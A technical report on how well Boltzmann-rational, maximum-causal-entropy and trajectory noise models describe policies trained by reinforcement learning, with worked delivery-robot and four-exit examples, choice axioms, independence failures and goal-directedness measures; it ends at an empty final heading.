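# How well Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models describe policies trained by reinforcement learning

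## Inferring a reward from behaviour: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers which reward function an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. Researchers use IRL to study animals, train robots from demonstrations and estimate what people want. These uses all require an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, because real agents do not always take the best action. The usual assumption, which originated in the study of human choice, is that better actions are exponentially more likely. Its two main versions are the Boltzmann-rational model and the maximum-entropy model. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also act with some randomness, but it arises differently, and the same formula may not fit them.

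### States, actions and values

The definitions in this section use the example of a delivery robot at a junction. If the robot turns left, it reaches a charging dock, receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. If it turns right, it enters a corridor and receives no reward for that step. In the corridor, it can drive forward to a parcel for a reward of 2 or stop and receive nothing. Either choice ends the episode.

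This is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the robot, the states are the junction, the corridor and the end, every transition is certain, and γ can be 0.9.

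A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. At the junction, for instance, a policy might give right a probability of 0.7 and left a probability of 0.3. The return is the sum of the rewards along a path, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step before it. Turning right and driving to the parcel has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

A Q-value is the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. The optimal Q-value, Q*, assumes optimal actions afterwards, so at the junction Q* is 1.8 for right and 1 for left, an action gap of 0.8. If the robot instead stops in the corridor half the time, the Q-value of turning right falls to 0.9, and left becomes the better action. Q-values therefore depend on the policy assumed to follow, and the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models differ in which policy they assume.

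Entropy measures how random a choice is. For probabilities p it is −Σ p log p. With natural logarithms, a 50/50 choice has entropy 0.69, the robot's 70/30 policy has 0.61, and a policy that always turns right has 0. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q, and equals Σ p log(p/q). The 70/30 policy has a KL divergence of 0.08 from the 50/50 one. KL divergence is not symmetric, and it is infinite if p gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under q.

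### Bayes' rule over reward functions

Early work on IRL assumed that the agent behaves optimally. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises the set of all reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. This set is large, and it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since that makes every policy optimal. The assumption is also brittle. If a robot turns left on one trip in a hundred and right on the rest, assuming optimality rules out every reward under which turning right is strictly better.

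Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), replaced the single answer with a probability distribution. They treat each action as evidence and apply Bayes' rule to reward functions:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

Here D is the observer's list of state–action pairs. The prior, P(R), is what the observer believed about the reward beforehand, for instance that most states carry no reward. The noise model, or likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability that an agent with reward R would have acted this way. P(D) is the same for every R and only makes the posterior sum to one. The actions therefore affect the posterior only through the noise model, and without one an observer cannot learn anything about the reward from even a perfect record of behaviour.

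In Ramachandran and Amir's noise model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its optimal Q-value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in the state, and the function is a softmax. Ramachandran and Amir wrote the parameter as α and described it as the observer's degree of confidence that the agent picks good actions. Skalse and Abate write it as β and use α for the weight on entropy in a different model. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) describes the model's limits in terms of the temperature, 1/β. As the temperature falls to zero, the agent always takes the best action, and as it grows without bound, the agent chooses actions at random. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the formula unchanged, which makes β hard to estimate.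 The model also assumes that the policy does not change over time, so the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampling algorithm converges quickly uses only the exponent, as if the denominator were the same for every reward. But the denominator depends on the reward. If a reward raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount, the exponent and the denominator both grow, and the probability of choosing each action stays the same. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the sum in full. They also allow an observer to replace the softmax with a model in which the agent is rational except for rare deviations, or with a model of some specific irrationality. This changes only the likelihood, while the prior and Bayes' rule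 stay the same.

### One update, worked through

Suppose an observer of the delivery robot considers two possible rewards, A and B, and gives each a prior probability of one half. Under reward A, the dock is worth 1 and the parcel 2, as before. Reward B is the same except that the parcel is worth 0. The robot turns right at the junction, and the observer assumes it chooses by a softmax with β = 1.

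Under A the optimal Q-values are 1.8 for right and 1 for left, so the probability of turning right is e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^1) = 6.05 / 8.77 = 0.69. Under B they are 0 for right and 1 for left, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^1) = 0.27. The posterior probability of A is then

(0.5 × 0.69) / (0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.72

One right turn has moved the observer from 50% to 72%. How far the observer moves depends heavily on the noise model, as becomes plain if the prior and the action stay fixed and only the noise model changes:

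| Noise model | Probability of right under A | Probability of right under B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| Best action, except a uniformly random one 10% of the time | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Best action always | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The random-one-time-in-ten model differs from a softmax in that the size of the action gap has no effect. The posterior would be 0.95 whether the parcel was worth 2 or 200. Under the softmax with β = 1, a parcel worth 200 would make a right turn practically certain and raise the posterior for A to 0.79. An observer who assumes a softmax therefore infers the strength of a preference from how often the agent acts on it, even if the agent's action frequencies carry no information about that strength.

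### Where the softmax came from

The formula is older than reinforcement learning. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about how people choose from a menu. As *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) states it, the probability of choosing an option from a large menu equals the probability of choosing it from a smaller menu drawn from it, times the probability that the choice from the large menu falls inside the smaller one. So the odds of choosing coffee over tea do not change when the host also offers milk. If the axiom holds, each option has a positive strength v, and people choose it with probability proportional to that strength. Writing v as exp(u) makes the rule a softmax over the utilities u.

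Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, connected this rule to a theory of human error that L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. The theory describes laboratory tasks such as judging which of several tones is loudest. Each option has a true value plus some random noise, and the subject picks the option with the largest total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the double exponential distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly Luce's. Yellott proved that no other independent and identically distributed noise gives Luce's probabilities once the experiment includes choices among three options. For choices between two, however, Thurstone's original normally distributed noise makes almost the same predictions, so experiments on pairs can hardly distinguish it from double exponential noise.

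Ramachandran and Amir extended the rule to sequences of decisions by replacing utility with Q*. They defend the exponential briefly, saying that it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". One advantage they list is that the observer need not assume the expert is infallible, and one use is modelling the quirks of human poker players.

They also had artificial agents in mind. They name an agent that learned its policy by reinforcement learning as a possible expert, but exclude one that explores with an epsilon-greedy rule (the best action, except for a random one at a fixed rate). In their experiments, which used random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, one agent learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates Q-values from experience, and the experimenters kept it from fully converging. Another agent planned a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the true reward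 more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm from both kinds of behaviour. This is decent evidence that allowing for some error works better than allowing for none, but it doesn't show that the agents' errors followed an exponential, because the experiments never compared the agents' action frequencies with the formula.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the maximum-entropy model to predict the routes of taxi drivers. Its data were GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, which the paper describes as noisy and imperfect. The model represents each route by features such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the drivers' average features. The model uses the one with the highest entropy, on the ground that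 any other would build in preferences that the data do not support. In a deterministic road network, this choice makes the probability of a whole route proportional to the exponential of its reward.

On held-out trips, the most likely route under this model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 77.3% for Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action softmax and 72.4% for a simple fastest-route rule. Both noise models therefore predicted human drivers' routes tolerably well, and about equally well. In a later paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, the same researchers presented the approach as a general model of human decisions.

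In 2010 Ziebart developed the version now in common use, maximum causal entropy, in which the agent maximises reward plus a weight α times the entropy of its choices over the whole future. Skalse and Abate also justify this version by appeal to human behaviour. A traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because one missed connection would ruin the faster route. A preference for options that survive a few mistakes looks roughly like a preference for entropy. They say the field moved away from assuming perfect optimality because people make mistakes and have limited information and limited capacity to think. They regard the standard models as wrong in detail even for people, and point to measurable differences between human demonstrations and synthetic ones.

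### Where a trained agent's randomness comes from

A trained agent departs from the best action because of its loss function, its exploration rule and its unfinished training, not the lapses of attention that a softmax can account for. Each of these causes produces a different pattern of departures.

If the loss function contains an entropy term, the agent keeps some randomness even where it has learned which action is best. An exploration rule adds random actions at a rate the programmer set, often regardless of how bad those actions are. A robot that explores uniformly is as likely to drive off a ledge as to take a slightly slower road, and an observer who assumes a softmax will underestimate how bad driving off the ledge is.

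Errors from unfinished training are different again, because they repeat. Suppose reward A is the true one, but the delivery robot stopped learning too early and wrongly rates left above right. Without exploration, it will turn left on every visit. An observer using the softmax with β = 1 treats each left turn as an independent draw, so after five visits the likelihood ratio is 73 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward, even though all five turns come from a single mistake.

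The softmax model needs checking separately for each training method. A soft-optimal agent maximises reward plus α times entropy, so by construction its policy is a softmax with β = 1/α, over Q-values that include future entropy as well as reward. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest learned Q-value, and an epsilon-greedy agent does the same but substitutes a random action at a fixed rate. An agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts its action probabilities directly, in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected, often with a bonus for entropy in the states it visits. A KL-penalised agent, in practice usually a language model, maximises reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the model it started as, so its action probabilities depend on that model's probabilities as well as the reward.

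## Three models of a noisily rational agent

An observer who models an agent with a softmax over Q-values must decide how the agent will act after the current step, since the Q-values depend on it. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next step on. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that the agent keeps choosing at random, and it adds a bonus for that randomness to the Q-values. The trajectory model makes the probability of a whole path grow exponentially with its return, so it needs no Q-values. The three models often give similar results, but they can differ greatly in small examples.

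### Boltzmann rationality

A Boltzmann-rational policy is the softmax from Ramachandran and Amir's noise model, with π(a|s) proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)). The optimal Q-values solve the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q*(s′, b)]

Here E averages over the possible next states s′, and the maximum stands for perfect play from s′ onwards, but a Boltzmann-rational agent does not play perfectly. With β = 1, the delivery robot in the corridor drives to the parcel with probability 0.88 and stops with probability 0.12. Turning right at the junction therefore earns it 1.59 on average, not the 1.8 used in the softmax. So the model describes an agent that can make a mistake at any step but chooses each action as if it will make none afterwards.

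### Maximum causal entropy

The soft-optimal policy starts from an objective for the whole future. Skalse and Abate define it as the policy that maximises

E[Σ_t γ^t (R_t + α H_t)]

where R_t is the reward at step t and H_t is the entropy of the policy in the state the agent is in at step t. The solution is again a softmax, with β = 1/α, but over soft Q-values. These solve the soft Bellman equation:

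Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b) / α)

The second line replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp is at least as large as the maximum and exceeds it by at most α log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. The excess is largest when all actions are equally good. As α falls to zero, the log-sum-exp approaches the maximum and the soft-optimal policy approaches an optimal one.

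Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q*, give a quick argument for why entropy leads to this formula. Take one state, and let p be any set of action probabilities. Some algebra shows that

Σ_a p(a) Q_soft(s, a) + α H(p) = V_soft(s) − α KL(p ‖ π)

where π is the softmax policy. The left side is what the agent wants to maximise. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if p equals π, so the softmax is the unique best choice and V_soft is what it achieves. To extend the result to many steps, they show that each application of the soft Bellman equation shrinks the difference between any two guesses at the values by at least a factor of γ. If γ is below 1, repeated application therefore ends at a single solution.

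For the delivery robot with α = 1, the corridor has a soft value of log(e² + e⁰) = 2.13, of which 1.76 is expected reward and 0.37 is entropy. After discounting, turning right has a soft Q-value of 1.91, compared with 1 for turning left. The robot turns right with probability 0.71, whereas the Boltzmann-rational model gives 0.69. An observer would need to watch thousands of trips to notice the difference.

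The same equation has two other derivations, and neither assumes that the agent likes randomness. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) apply the principle behind the taxi-route model to policies. Among the policies that reproduce the agent's average features, the observer picks the one with the highest causal entropy. Solving this problem yields the soft Bellman equation, and the multipliers that enforce the averages act as the weights of a reward function. The entropy here represents the observer's ignorance, but the resulting predictions are the same as for an agent that seeks entropy.

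Economists derive the same choice rule from hidden tastes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out their dynamic discrete choice model, in which each action's value receives a random shock at the moment of choice. The shocks follow the type I extreme value distribution, which is the double exponential distribution from Yellott's theorem. Apart from a constant, the log-sum-exp of the action values is the expected value of the best option, including its shock. If the shocks are real tastes that only the agent can see, extra options are worth having because a new option may suit the agent better. Extra options only add chances to make a mistake if the shocks are errors.

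### The four exits

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Action A leads to a room with one exit, worth 1. Action B leads to a room with four exits, worth 0.8 each. There is no discounting, and β = α = 1.

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the choice probabilities depend only on the best exit in each room. Q* is 1 for A and 0.8 for B, so the probability of A is e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.8) = 0.55.

In the soft-optimal model, A has a soft Q-value of log(e¹) = 1 because it leads to only one exit. B leads to four exits, so its soft Q-value is log(4 e^0.8) = 0.8 + log 4 = 2.19. The probability of choosing A is e¹ / (e¹ + e^2.19) = 0.23. The soft-optimal agent usually chooses B, even though its exits are worse, because it has more of them. A sampler trained on this objective also gives more weight to options with more paths.

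The size of the disagreement depends on β:

| β = 1/α | Probability of A, Boltzmann-rational | Probability of A, soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 50 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Near β = 0, the Boltzmann-rational agent is indifferent between the two actions, while the soft-optimal agent is indifferent among the five exits. The soft-optimal agent favors A over B only when β × 0.2 exceeds log 4, at a β of about 7. The choice of model hardly matters for a nearly greedy agent, but it matters a great deal at β = 1. An observer who knows that A is worth 1, sees a soft-optimal agent choose it 23% of the time, and assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the best exit behind B is worth 2.19, nearly three times its true value.

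### The trajectory model

The trajectory model gives a probability to each complete path:

P(path) ∝ P(the environment's transitions along the path) × exp(β × return)

The maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi routes is of this kind. It normalises once over all routes, whereas a softmax policy normalises separately at each junction. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same form from Bayes' rule. He adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step for whether the step was optimal, and sets the probability of yes to the exponential of the reward. He then calculates how likely each path is, given a yes at every step.

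If the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, the trajectory model and the soft-optimal model are identical. With α = 1, the log-probability of each action in the soft-optimal policy is Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s), which equals the reward plus V_soft of the next state minus V_soft of the current one. Adding these terms along a path cancels every intermediate value and leaves the return minus V_soft of the starting state. Since the starting state is the same for every path, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return. In the four-exits example, the path through A has weight e¹ and the four other paths have weight e^0.8 each, so A again has probability 0.23.

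Discounting makes the match slightly inexact. Gleave and Toyer prove the equivalence for what they call the discounted likelihood, which raises the probability of the action at step t to the power γ^t, but the equivalence does not hold exactly for ordinary probabilities. For the delivery robot with γ = 0.9, weighting whole paths by the exponential of their discounted return gives a right turn a probability of 0.72, while the soft-optimal policy gives it 0.71.

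Random environments cause a much bigger problem, as an example that Gleave and Toyer simplify from Ziebart's thesis shows. An agent can take a long, safe road to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster worth −100 the other half. The expected reward of the shortcut is −49.5, so with β = 1 and no discounting, both softmax models give it a probability of about 10⁻²². In the trajectory model, the safe path has weight e¹, the shortcut that reaches the goal has weight ½e¹, and the shortcut that ends in disaster has weight ½e⁻¹⁰⁰. This last weight is negligible, so the shortcut gets a probability of one third, and making the disaster worse would not change this.

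| | Boltzmann-rational | Soft-optimal | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (one exit) over B (four exits) | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Probability of the risky shortcut | about 10⁻²² | about 10⁻²² | 0.33 |

A comparison of the value equations locates the error. With β = 1 and no discounting, they are:

Soft-optimal: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

Trajectory: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

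The soft-optimal model averages over what the environment might do before exponentiating. The trajectory model exponentiates first, so one very good outcome dominates the average however bad the others are. Levine describes the resulting Q-values as optimistic and the behaviour as risk-seeking. His derivation conditions on every step having been optimal, which shifts the probabilities of the environment's moves as well as the agent's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the agent "implicitly assumes it can influence the dynamics", which no real policy can do. Half of all attempts at the shortcut end in disaster, but the trajectory model assigns almost no probability to those paths. Levine and the survey both repair the derivation by allowing only path distributions that keep the environment's true transition probabilities, which recovers the soft Bellman equation.

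A related fault is that an agent that maximises the entropy of whole paths will seek out places where the environment is unpredictable. This happens because the entropy of a path is the entropy of the agent's actions plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition term "bonus entropy". Causal entropy leaves this term out because it measures the randomness of each action given only what has happened up to that point, which is what "causal" means in the model's name.

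The literature does not always distinguish the two models. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) corrects an earlier claim about the causal-entropy solution for random environments, which used the plain reward instead of the soft Q-value. A textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), does warn that the plain exponential of return is valid only in deterministic environments. The trajectory model is still used partly because, in a deterministic environment, an algorithm can apply it without knowing the transition function. Gleave and Toyer note that this is why the main theorems behind adversarial IRL, a method that scales to simulated robots and Atari games, assume deterministic environments.

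### Axioms that lead to the soft Bellman equation

Luce's axiom gives a softmax choice rule for a single menu, but it doesn't specify the value of reaching a menu, which is where the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models differ. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, looks for axioms that determine both the choice rule and this value.

He begins with a conflict. In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. The soft value of a state is higher than that. The delivery robot's corridor, for instance, has a soft value of 2.13 although the robot's average reward there is 1.76. Pitis's way out is to separate chance from choice. He applies expected utility to the randomness of the environment only, which gives the averaging in Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. He then places four conditions on the agent's own choices, where q_a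 is the Q-value of action a:

- Policy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q-values, and not on which other actions are available.
- Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose if the agent could no longer take it.
- Policy monotonicity: if q_a is greater than q_b, the agent chooses a more often than b.
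- Value monotonicity: improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

Pitis's theorem covers agents with at least three actions and a discount factor below 1. Such an agent meets all these conditions if and only if, for some β > 0, its policy is a softmax, its values include an entropy term of weight 1/β, and its Q-values solve the soft Bellman equation.

The softmax follows from policy IIA. We write the ratio of the probabilities of a and b as ψ(q_a − q_b). The ratio for a and b times the ratio for b and c must equal the ratio for a and c, so ψ(x) ψ(y) = ψ(x + y) for all gaps x and y. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(x) = exp(βx).

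The entropy term comes from value IIA. A menu of three actions must have the same value whether one adds the second action before the third or the third before the second. Together with the softmax, this forces the relation

π(a|s) = 1 − exp(−β × loss from removing a)

We can check this with the room with four exits, which has a soft value of 0.8 + log 4 = 2.19. Closing one exit lowers the value by 0.29, to 0.8 + log 3 = 1.90. This gives 1 − e^−0.29 = 0.25, which matches the probability of taking any one of the four exits.

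The theorem selects the model that this report calls soft-optimal, although the paper's title refers to Boltzmann rationality. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a menu's value is the value of its best option, so removing any inferior action does not change the menu's value. But the inferior actions have different probabilities, so the model violates value IIA. The trajectory model fails at an earlier point, because it does not average over the environment's randomness.

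The proof requires at least three actions. With only two, its ratio condition imposes no constraint, and many increasing curves satisfy policy IIA, including the one that normally distributed noise produces. Yellott's theorem has the same limitation. So for an agent with two actions in every state, like the delivery robot, IIA is no reason to prefer an exponential.

How persuasive the result is depends mostly on value IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption responsible for much of the result. Pitis also says that the axioms do not explain why having a choice is valuable, and some agents may not value it. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion*, study a wider family of models. The standard discounted softmax is the special case in which adding an option always makes a set of options more attractive. Under the softmax, a fifth exit worth −5 would make room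 B slightly more attractive, even though the exit would lower the agent's average reward. In other models in the family, the agent prefers to remove options whose value falls below a threshold.

The axioms also don't determine β. Pitis proves that the soft-optimal agent's return, excluding the entropy term, never falls as β rises and is always within log|A| / (β(1 − γ)) of the optimal return. A designer who cared only about return in a fully observed environment would therefore raise β without limit. For this reason, Pitis treats the choice between the hard and soft Bellman equations as a design decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose.

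### Where independence fails

IIA is reasonable if the actions are distinct, but it fails badly if some are near-copies of others. The classic example is a commuter who chooses between a car and a red bus. Painting half the buses blue should not make the commuter more likely to travel by bus, but it does in a softmax model with red and blue buses as separate options. In Pitis's version, a language model has 11 candidate responses of equal value, and 10 of them are paraphrases of one another. The softmax gives each response a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the one distinct response gets 9%.

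The four-exits example has the same weakness. If the four exits are doors onto the same street, a modeller could describe them as one exit. The soft-optimal probability of A would then rise from 0.23 to 0.55, though nothing in the world has changed. Duplicates further down the path don't affect the Boltzmann-rational model, because it uses only the value of the best continuation, but duplicates in the current state do. If the agent has two buttons that both perform A, the total probability of A rises from 0.55 to 0.71. An observer who uses either model needs to know how finely the agent divides its options.

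Nested logit, a model that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, is the usual fix. The agent first chooses a group of similar actions, then chooses within it by a softmax with that group's own inverse temperature β_k. A second parameter, μ, controls how strongly a group's value affects the probability of choosing it. For the paraphrases, the group of ten gets 10^(μ/β_k) times the weight of the single response. When μ = β_k, the model is the ordinary softmax, and the paraphrases get 91% of the probability. Their share falls to 76% at μ = β_k/2 and approaches 50% as μ/β_k approaches zero. The drawback is that someone has to decide which actions belong together.

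Some agents violate IIA for reasons unrelated to duplicates. An epsilon-greedy agent does so because it rarely chooses its second-best action until the best one is removed, and then usually chooses it. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible value for each action from its current beliefs and takes the highest, can also violate IIA. In an example from Pitis, action a is worth 2 or 5 and action b is worth 0 or 4, each with even odds. Between these two, the agent picks a three times as often as b. When a third action that is always worth 3 is added, the agent picks a only twice as often as b.

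The theorem is normative, so these violations do not contradict it. Luce wanted to model how people choose, whereas Pitis uses his axioms to prescribe how an agent should choose. A trained agent satisfies the axioms only if its loss function and training happen to produce a policy that does. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a particular trained agent is soft-optimal.

Pitis suggests testing IIA by checking whether the log-odds between two actions change when other actions are added or removed. A neural network can pass this test simply because of its output layer. Most networks with a discrete set of actions compute a score for each action and put the scores through a softmax. If an experimenter blocks one action and rescales the probabilities of the rest, the ratios between those probabilities stay the same, whatever the scores represent. Policy IIA also requires the scores to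 increase linearly with the Q-values, which a softmax output layer does not guarantee.

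## How to tell whether a noise model fits a policy

One way to test whether a softmax describes an agent is to find the reward and the β that make the agent's actions most probable, then check how probable they are. This test can't fail if the observer may pick any reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) points out in a footnote that every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward.

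### A reward for every policy

To construct such a reward, pick any β > 0 and set

Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s)

The softmax of βQ is then π itself, because the exponential undoes the logarithm and the probabilities already sum to one. Next, solve the Bellman equation for the reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)]

Under this reward, Q satisfies the Bellman equation for optimal play. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q is Q*. Adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the softmax, so many different rewards produce the same policy.

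Suppose a designer trains the delivery robot on reward A (dock 1, parcel 2) but stops too early. The robot turns right only 30% of the time, but once in the corridor it drives on to the parcel on 90% of visits. With β = 1, the parcel has to be worth log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 more than stopping. If stopping and turning give no reward, turning right has a Q* of 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98. The dock's value has to exceed that by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so it is about 2.8. The half-trained robot therefore fits the Boltzmann-rational model perfectly under a reward of 2.8 for the dock and 2.2 for the parcel, and both values look plausible.

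The soft-optimal model has the same problem. Let R(s, a) = α log π(a|s), which rewards the agent for doing what it already does. The soft value of every state is then α log Σ_a π(a|s) = 0, so the soft Q-values equal the rewards whatever the environment's dynamics.

A good fit is therefore evidence for the noise model only if something limits the choice of reward, and the best limit is knowing the reward. Under reward A, the robot's log-odds of driving on over stopping are 2.2 for an action gap of 2, a ratio of 1.1. Its log-odds of right over left are −0.85 for a gap of 0.8, a ratio of −1.1. No single β fits both, so the Boltzmann-rational model with reward A does not describe the robot's policy. Researchers who train an agent can usually run this test because they wrote the reward, but observers of people usually can't. Even when the training reward is known, a bad fit may mean either that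 the noise model is wrong or that the agent learned to pursue something other than that reward.

An observer who doesn't know the reward can test a noise model by restricting the reward to a small class. A policy with four actions has three free numbers in each state, but a reward that depends only on the state has one, so most policies don't exactly fit any such reward under the model.

The observer can also watch the agent in several environments that share one reward. Put a door in front of the robot's corridor that opens with probability p, and let a closed door end the episode with no reward. The log-odds of turning right are then

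β (r + 0.9 p V − d)

where r is the reward for the turn itself, V is the best value available in the corridor, and d is the value of the dock. A Boltzmann-rational robot's log-odds must lie on a straight line in p. Any two settings of the door determine a line, and a third tests it. This is weak evidence if the robot ignores the door, since a flat line is also a line. Such a robot fits a reward that charges 0.85 for turning right, charges 2.2 for stopping, and pays for nothing else.

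*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its objections is that detecting a goal from behaviour amounts to probing for unspecified objectives. That is a fair objection to fitting an unrestricted reward, but it applies much less to testing how well one stated reward and one stated noise model predict an agent's actions.

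### Measures of fit

The most common measure is the average log-likelihood, which is the mean log-probability that the model gives to the actions the agent took. With enough data, and averaging over the states the agent visits, it splits into two parts:

average log-likelihood = −H(π) − KL(π ‖ model)

A model's expected negative log-likelihood on an agent's actions is the entropy of the agent's policy plus the KL divergence from that policy to the model. The entropy depends only on how random the agent is, so even a perfect model of a very random agent can have a low log-likelihood. A better measure of fit is the KL divergence from the agent's policy to the nearest soft-optimal policy, the one with the best β. It is zero if and only if the model is exactly right in the states the agent visits. Computing it requires the agent's action probabilities, or enough repeated visits to the same states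 to estimate them.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a third measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. MEG is the predictive gain over a uniform guess:

MEG(π) = max_β E_π[Σ_t (log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/|A|))]

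Here π_β is the soft-optimal policy for a given utility function and inverse temperature β, and the sum runs over all the agent's decisions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The running example for maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, at even odds. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the action gap is 2. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The softmax gives this probability when e^(2β) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so β = log 2 = 0.69. The model's average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets log ½ = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, the model predicts every move with certainty, and MEG is 0.69 nats.

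Fitting β makes MEG independent of the scale of the utility. With β fixed at 1 instead, the model's average log-probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese is −0.13, and doubling the utility raises it to −0.018 even though the mouse behaves the same. With MEG, doubling the utility only halves the best β. Multiplying the utility by a negative number doesn't change MEG either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with β at minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be given a sign. Anyone who uses MEG to test for noisy rationality should at least check the sign of β.

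MEG is not a pure measure of fit. Rearranging its definition gives

MEG(π) = KL(π ‖ uniform) − KL(π ‖ nearest soft-optimal policy)

with both divergences summed over the agent's decisions. The score of 0.19 for the 80% mouse is low because the mouse is fairly random, not because the softmax describes it badly. In fact the softmax describes it perfectly, since one free parameter can always match one probability. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions and actions, so raw scores from environments of different sizes aren't comparable.

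MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Computing MEG requires running policies in the environment, so a log of behaviour isn't enough. The computation may also be intractable in large environments. Their experiments used a gridworld of 40 squares, where the score fell towards zero as an epsilon-greedy policy became more random. MEG covers only the states the agent visits, so two nearly identical policies that differ in their first action can get very different scores. The score also depends on which variables the utility can refer to. If these include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as states. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be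 very insightful.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "goal-directedness" for a different quantity. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by making full use of its capabilities, so that 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. This measure can identify agents that underuse their capabilities, but it can't test a noise model, because two agents can lose the same amount of return through different kinds of mistake.

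### Log-odds and action gaps

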